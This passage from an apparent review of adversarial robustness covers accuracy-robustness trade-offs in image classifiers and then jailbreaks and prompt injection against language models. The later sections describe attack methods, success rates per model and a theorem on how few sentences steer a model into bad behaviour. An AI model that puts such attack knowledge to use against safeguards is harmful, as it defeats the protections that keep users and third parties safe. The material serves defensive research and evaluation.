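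In their example, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes as wide as the budget. A perfect classifier has a standard error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within reach of a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, so its standard and robust errors are both 50%. The conflict arises because the budget is too large for the task, which lets the attacker move any input to where the other label is correct.

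Zhang and colleagues based a training method, TRADES, on this decomposition. It minimises

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x')),$$

where $x'$ is any permitted version of $x$. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs, and the second penalises predictions that change under attack. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance. The table shows its effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255.

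| $\beta$ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.1% |

On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the same increase in $\beta$ raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered standard accuracy by only 0.25 percentage points. The decomposition does not itself imply a conflict, because one classifier could make both errors zero. The table shows a trade-off for one network, one training set and one method.

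### Exact trade-offs for Gaussian data

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated the whole trade-off for a task where the model predicts a number. The target is $\theta_0 \cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. If the model predicts $\theta \cdot x$, its error on an unaltered input is normal with variance $s^2 = \sigma^2 + \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of $\epsilon$ can increase the size of any error by $\epsilon\|\theta\|$. The average squared errors are therefore

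$$\text{standard: } s^2, \qquad \text{under attack: } s^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\, s\,\|\theta\| + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

Every optimal compromise shrinks all the true weights $\theta_0$ by the same factor. With $\sigma = \|\theta_0\| = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the true weights give an error of 1 without an attack and 2.05 under attack. Shrinking them to about 52% of their size gives the lowest possible error under attack, 1.76, but raises the error without an attack to 1.23. More data cannot remove this conflict. As in the striped example, the attack changes the quantity the model should predict, while the target stays fixed.

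The amount of data affects whether adversarial training helps or hurts on unaltered inputs. With fewer examples than parameters, moderate adversarial training lowers the standard error because it shrinks the weights, which also reduces overfitting. With ten examples per parameter, it soon raises the standard error. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks, most clearly on MNIST. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many.

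The two-class Gaussian model used earlier for non-robust features has a similar conflict. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* shows that its most robust classifier has weights $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ and $-\mu$ are the class means, $\Sigma$ is the covariance and $\tau$ grows with the ℓ2 budget. With no attacker, $\tau$ is zero and this is the most accurate classifier. In the example with one strong, noisy coordinate and one weak, precise coordinate, a budget of 0.2 gives these results:

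| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Most robust | 85.5% | 79.6% |

If the coordinates are independent and equally noisy, the perturbation budget does not change the direction of the weights, so robustness and accuracy do not conflict. In a Gaussian task, the two therefore conflict only when some useful directions are noisier than others.

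### How far apart image classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness and accuracy conflict on real image data by measuring the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 (54/255) apart, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget. On the other datasets they measured, the separation was at least three times the usual budget.

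If all possible images were this far apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest image would withstand changes of up to 27/255, by the argument given earlier for localised classes. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in these datasets. They attributed it to training methods that either do not make networks smooth enough around the images or generalise poorly.

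This is good evidence against a conflict like the one in the striped example, but it doesn't rule one out for photographs in general. The measurement covers only tens of thousands of images, which are bound to be far apart in 3,072 dimensions, while the classifier in the argument depends on every image that could occur. Nearest-neighbour classification of CIFAR-10 pixels using only the training images is far less accurate than a neural network. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that attacks at 8/255 sometimes erase an object's identity.

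### Classifiers that are too simple

A robust and accurate classifier may exist but be more complex than the classifiers under consideration. Nakkiran proposed this explanation in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), describing tasks that a simple classifier can solve accurately, even with random noise, but that only a more complex one can solve robustly.

Schmidt and colleagues' data with coordinates of $+1$ or $-1$ are similar. If 3,072 coordinates each equal the label with probability 55%, the sign of their sum is almost always right, but an attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.2 makes it almost always wrong. Rounding the coordinates first undoes the attack, but the classifier is then no longer linear. For one of his tasks, as Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) recount in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*,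 Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier satisfies

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some $\gamma > 0$. As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error has to approach 100%.

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the loss of accuracy in deep networks, because such networks can fit even random labels. But fitting a training set is easier than being robust on new images. Li, Jin and colleagues showed that for some well-separated classes, only exponentially large networks can be robust on new inputs. No one knows whether classifying photographs robustly requires networks larger than today's.

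### Where the best robust boundary lies

Morris and colleagues placed no restriction on the classifier. They compared the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible standard error, with the classifier that has the lowest robust error for a budget $\epsilon$. Within any bounded region, the two decision boundaries are at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$ apart if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and order $\epsilon$ if it is smooth. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is close to 1 for images at any realistic budget.

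One dimension is enough to show why the boundary moves so little. Suppose class A lies mostly to the left and class B mostly to the right, and their densities cross at 0. Near that point, the density of A falls with slope $a$ and that of B rises with slope $b$. A threshold at $t$ fails under attack on every A to the right of $t-\epsilon$ and every B to the left of $t+\epsilon$. At the best threshold, the density of A at $t-\epsilon$ equals that of B at $t+\epsilon$, which gives

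$$t = \epsilon\,\frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

The threshold moves by less than $\epsilon$, and not at all if the slopes are equal. The extra standard error is $(a+b)t^2/2$, which is of order $\epsilon^2$.

The theorem bounds geometric accuracy, meaning the distance between the boundaries, rather than test error. The increase in test error also depends on how many inputs lie between the boundaries and how clearly those inputs belong to one class. A small shift through a dense region can therefore raise test error more than a large shift through an empty region, which doesn't change it at all. The theorem also doesn't establish how robust the best robust classifier is, and even that classifier fails often if the classes overlap heavily.

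The theorem also requires both densities to be continuous and to cross at a definite rate at the Bayes boundary. Its constants depend on these densities, so the striped example, whose stripes shrink with the budget, doesn't contradict the theorem. Tsipras and colleagues' distribution doesn't meet the continuity requirement, because its first feature takes only two values.

Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets. Ignoring logarithms and constants, it needs about $\epsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples for the $\sqrt\epsilon$ bound and slightly more than $\epsilon^{-2d}$ for the $\epsilon$ bound. Even if images varied in only 20 dimensions, the $\sqrt\epsilon$ bound would require about $10^{45}$ examples at a budget of 8/255. The result makes a large inherent conflict less plausible for smooth distributions, but it gives no guarantee for a network trained on 50,000 images.

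### Losses from finite data and from training

Raghunathan and colleagues showed how robust training can hurt accuracy even when the model family contains a perfect classifier. In their smallest example, the target is a noiseless linear function of three coordinates, and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, 0)$ and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$. The learner then chooses $(0,0,0)$. Adding the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct target, 1, changes the choice to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is wrong. If the second coordinate has ten times the variance of the first, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

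Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled inputs, and it can raise the standard error in the same way. Enough data prevents this increase, because it leaves only one possible set of weights. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in the linear model, self-training on unlimited unlabelled inputs also prevents it and makes the robust error equal to the standard error.

On CIFAR-10, self-training recovered about half of the standard accuracy lost to adversarial training. A WideResNet-28-10 had a standard accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training, 87.3% after adversarial training, and 91.8% when adversarial training also used 500,000 unlabelled images. Whether robustness and accuracy conflict also depends on how the images are changed. Training another network on rotated and shifted images raised its accuracy under such changes from 0.2% to 73.9% and its standard accuracy from 94.6%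 to 95.0%.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in standard accuracy from adversarial training shrinks as the labelled training set grows, whereas Tsipras and colleagues found that the drop emerges as the set grows. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* shows how both can be true, giving a model in which, for a weak attacker, the drop first grows with more data and then disappears.

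Some of the loss also comes from how adversarial training treats particular images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified training images whose predicted label an attacker could already change with a tenth of the usual budget. Using weaker changes on these images during training improved standard accuracy and hardly affected robustness, so at least part of the usual accuracy loss is unnecessary for robustness. Weakening the changes on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

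In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) argue that adversarial training overemphasizes difficult images. In an adversarially trained network, successful attacks changed the output scores less than failed attacks did. They inferred that the network had already become insensitive to the successful perturbations and that the decision boundary was misplaced. But a selection effect could produce the same pattern, because an attack needs only a small change in the scores when an image is close to the boundary.

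### The gap in earlier and current networks

The table compares the standard accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks with and without robust training at about 8/255. The last row uses the RobustBench scores given at the start. The attacks differ in strength, so the robust accuracies are only roughly comparable.

| Robust training | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, robust training | Gap in points | Robust accuracy |
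|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, small ResNet | 92.20% | 79.57% | 12.6 | 41.93% |
| Zhang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 95.29% | 84.92% | 10.4 | 56.61% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 | 45.8% |
| The same, with unlabelled images | 95.2% | 91.8% | 3.4 | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 94.78% | 92.44% | 2.3 | 67.31% |

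Standard and robust accuracy have risen together, so most of the early loss in accuracy cannot have come from a conflict between the two in the data distribution. The last three rows use the same architecture and differ mainly in training data, so the network families were not the main obstacle either.

The table somewhat understates the remaining gap, because its ordinary networks were trained without extra images. Carmon and colleagues' ordinary network reached 96.4% with 500,000 extra images, 4 points above the last row and 2.7 above the top RobustBench entry. Part of this gap may come from a real conflict between robustness and accuracy at 8/255. When a permitted change erases the object in a picture, robust training still uses the original label, which encourages the network to ignore changes that should affect its answer. It is unknown how much this lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

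## Whether theories built for images explain attacks on language models

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and developers train them to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content this training should have blocked. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Both resemble adversarial examples because someone chooses an input to make a normally reliable model fail. But the theories built for images rely on assumptions that may not hold for text.

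### What changes from pixels to text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary that often has about 50,000 entries. Its first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and all later computation is continuous. An attacker can usually choose only tokens, and so cannot take a small step along the gradient. Explanations based on linearity, random weights or Lipschitz constants describe such steps, so they apply to embeddings but not directly to text.

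Searching for an adversarial prompt is harder than searching for an adversarial image because the image attacker has a reliable gradient to follow. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes optimisation over tokens as close to random search. The number of options doesn't explain the difficulty, since there are about $10^{94}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, far fewer than the roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted versions of a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255.

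Changes to text also need not be small. Image attacks are limited to small changes because a large change can alter the correct answer. A classifier is right to say "dog" after someone replaces a cat with a dog. But a language model should never give dangerous instructions, however someone words the request, so there is no natural limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Without such a limit, results about the distance to the nearest error, such as concentration bounds and certified radii, do not apply.

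When researchers limit what an attacker can change, discrete inputs sometimes help the defender. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) considers attackers who append a limited number of tokens to a harmful request. If the limit is 20, the defence removes up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on all 21 versions, including the full prompt. One version is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter recognises that request as harmful. The guarantee does not cover attackers who reword the request.

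Theories built for images assume that an attack leaves the correct label unchanged, whereas the correct output for a language model depends on a policy. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, define non-robust features by their correlation with the label. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report that even human evaluators often disagree about whether an answer breaks a policy. They also note that adversarial training needs a set of permitted changes, and nobody can list in advance every rewording that keeps a request harmful.

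Finally, a language model receives instructions and data in the same text. It should follow a sentence from its user but ignore the same sentence in a web page that the user asked it to summarise, so the right response depends on where the text came from. Theories built for images have no equivalent of this distinction, because they treat the whole input as evidence about one label.

### Attacks on activations and embeddings

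Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, avoided the problem of discrete inputs by letting the attacker add any vector to the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens. The attacker tried to force the model to continue with $t$ randomly chosen tokens. Fort's hypothesis was that image classifiers are vulnerable because they have far more input dimensions than output dimensions, and a language model makes it possible to vary both. The longest continuation that the attacker could force half the time followed

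$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n},$$

where $f$ is the share of embedding dimensions under attack, $n$ is the number of different texts on which the same change must work, and $\kappa$ is a constant for each model.

| Model | Parameters | Dimensions per token, $d$ | Output tokens controlled per attacked token, $\kappa$ | Dimensions per output token, $d/\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
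| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |

In the Pythia models, each attacked dimension controlled about 0.04 to 0.07 output tokens. Fort also attacked the smallest Pythia model by replacing tokens, and needed about eight input tokens to control one output token. Token attacks were therefore about 200 times weaker than embedding attacks. Comparing how many bits the attacker controls in each case predicts a factor of about 500. This is a good match for such a simple theory, and it suggests that the two kinds of attack have something in common.

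The scaling relation does little to explain why small changes succeed, because Fort did not limit the size of the change. Some linear limit is also unavoidable, since an attacker needs at least as many distinguishable inputs as there are continuations to choose from. Dimension cannot be the only influence on vulnerability, because three models in the table have 2,048 dimensions per token but their values of $\kappa$ differ by a factor of three. Ordinary and adversarially trained image networks also differ in vulnerability despite having the same input and output dimensions.

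In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that continuous theories carry over. They trained language models to refuse harmful requests even after an attacker had moved each token's embedding by up to 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. This made the models more robust to attacks on actual text and took about 1/299 of the computation of an earlier method that trained on token attacks. On one model trained this way, an attack that used another language model to repeatedly rewrite harmful requests succeeded for 10% of them, compared with 40% after the earlier method. Fine-tuning without attacks brought no gain.

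Across versions of one model, the loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under token attacks. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only four versions, so the exact figure means little. The protection against token attacks is more striking, because many of these attacks add text at the end of a prompt, which no small change to existing embeddings can reproduce. In image models, by contrast, robustness mostly disappeared when attacks exceeded the perturbation budget used in training.

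Both kinds of attack may act on the same internal features. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that an added string suppressed an activation direction that controls refusal in one model, and *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) argues more generally that such strings act as features. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis of why training on embedding changes protects against token attacks. The analysis is based on how models learn from examples in their input. *MixAT* (2025) combines training on embedding changes with training on token attacks and reports better results than with embedding changes alone.

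### Attacks in plain language

Many successful attacks are ordinary, meaningful text, such as role-play or persuasion. They change the whole request, so they are not small in any norm that image theories use. Rando and colleagues point out that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, while gradient methods beat people on image classifiers. If attacks on language models mainly exploited steep gradients, we would expect automated methods to beat people there too.

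Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared three kinds of attack on the same 200 harmful requests. The table gives the share that succeeded within ten steps.

| Model | Token search guided by gradients | Rewriting by another language model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
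| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The larger Qwen2.5 model resisted the gradient-guided search better but was hardly safer against the other attacks. Extra safety training made Qwen3 more robust to rewriting but less robust to the gradient-guided search. These attacks therefore exploit at least partly different weaknesses, and a theory of gradients could explain only some of the attacks.

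Token attacks also transfer between models less reliably than image attacks. Strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on one open model succeeded on another only 15% of the time. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 45% success rate for images altered to attack one multimodal model and then tried on another, though with a perturbation budget of 16/255. But token attacks sometimes transfer even from small open models to large commercial ones.

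Refusals can depend on style as well as content. Xhonneux and colleagues found that adversarially trained models refused harmless requests written in the style of their training data and answered harmful ones written in another style. The models had apparently learned to rely on style because it predicted the right response in training, much as image networks learn patterns that predict labels but that people don't use.

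### A limit theorem for mixtures of behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, developed a theory specifically for language models, and it does not require small changes. It gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and treats the probability of a text $s$ as a mixture:

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)P_+(s).$$

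Here $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is very small in a well-trained model. The argument then works as follows:

1. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the model continues like $P_-$ are $\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$.
2. Suppose that each sentence drawn from $P_-$ raises the logarithm of these odds by more than $\beta$ on average.
3. After about $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ such sentences, $P_-$ dominates, however small $\alpha$ was.

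More precisely, let $\gamma < 0$ be an upper limit on the expected score of $P_-$ after any prompt. For any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the model's next sentence has an expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With values of 20 and 10, and $\epsilon = 0.1$, two or three sentences are enough, although $\alpha$ is only about two in a billion. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds less than one sentence. The concentration theorems for images have a similar property, since reducing the error rate moves errors away only slowly.

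Other defences also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. Its required length grows in proportion to the length of any fixed protective text the developer places at the start. If the developer generates $n$ answers and picks the best, the attacker needs only $\log n/\beta$ more sentences.

The mixture is a weak assumption, because any distribution can be split in two. The theorem gets its strength from requiring that $P_-$ behave badly after every prompt and that the components remain distinguishable as the text gets longer. If a model has learned from many conversations in which a refusal follows harmful text, $P_+$ also gives harmful openings a high probability, so more harmful text may hardly favour $P_-$. Wolf and colleagues' theorem can allow the difference between the components to shrink slowly with length, but not to vanish.

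Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model. The experiments used a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned to behave badly in place of $P_-$. Text from this copy made the original model behave badly after roughly three sentences, about as many as the theory predicted. This shows that the mechanism can work in one model, but not that the assumptions hold for every behaviour. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, assumes that every sentence has a true score, and does not apply if training removes a behaviour completely.

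### Model size and adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) mainly studied classification tasks, which have a definite correct label, as image classification does. It tested models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest, but on spam detection, one model was easier to attack than a model about one-fiftieth its size.

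Newer comparisons also show that vulnerability does not simply rise or fall with model size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven models, but the correlation was not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but only 30.8% on a Llama model with 3 billion.

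Adversarial training helped much more. On several of Howe and colleagues' tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same robustness. The training attacks placed text at the end of the prompt, and larger models were also more robust when the attacker inserted it slightly earlier. No model reliably resisted insertions at the beginning.

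At every model size studied, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually have the advantage, but this is an extrapolation.

### Reasoning before answering

Theories built for images usually treat a classifier as a fixed function of its input, but reasoning models can spend more computation on a problem before answering. Zaremba and colleagues varied this computation in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training on the tasks. When the correct behaviour was unambiguous, as in arithmetic problems with misleading text, attack success often fell towards zero as computation increased. More computation also helped against embedding attacks that limited the size of each vector. It gave little protection when harmful requests could be reworded so that answering no longer clearly broke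 a policy.

The gain depends on the attacker and the task:

- Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a benefit in smaller open models too, but more reasoning made models less robust if the attacker could see the intermediate steps.
- In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), where models had to piece together a harmful goal from a long text, the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 80.4% at high effort.
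- In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacker model trained to write prompt injections succeeded within ten tries in 48.4% of cases against GPT-5.6-Terra at low effort and 43.6% at high effort.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when attacked inputs resemble the training data, so already robust models gain the most. As evidence, it reports that less robust models also benefit from extra computation when the attack budget is smaller. On this view, reasoning supplements adversarial training but does not replace it.

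### Why progress is hard to measure

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge can be wrong or vulnerable to attack itself, and a defence that filters answers in a similar way can score almost perfectly because it makes the same mistakes as the judge. A model that refuses every request also appears safe, so a test has to measure usefulness as well. Companies update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

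Weak attacks also make language-model defences look better than they are, as they did for image defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who adapted attacks to each of 12 recent defences and broke them more than 90% of the time. The original tests had reported failure rates near zero.

Rando and colleagues also argue that it is hard even to define what a language model must never say, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They are responding to the view that language models pose an easier problem because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Salvatore and colleagues, who linked the vulnerability of image networks to the dimension of their class regions, also warn that making a model behave well on all possible texts and images may be harder than making an image classifier robust.

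Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrow problems with formal definitions, such as attacks of limited length, to gain scientific understanding. Howe and colleagues' classification tasks and Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic problems nearly fit this description, and they produced clearer trends than open-ended requests for harmful content.
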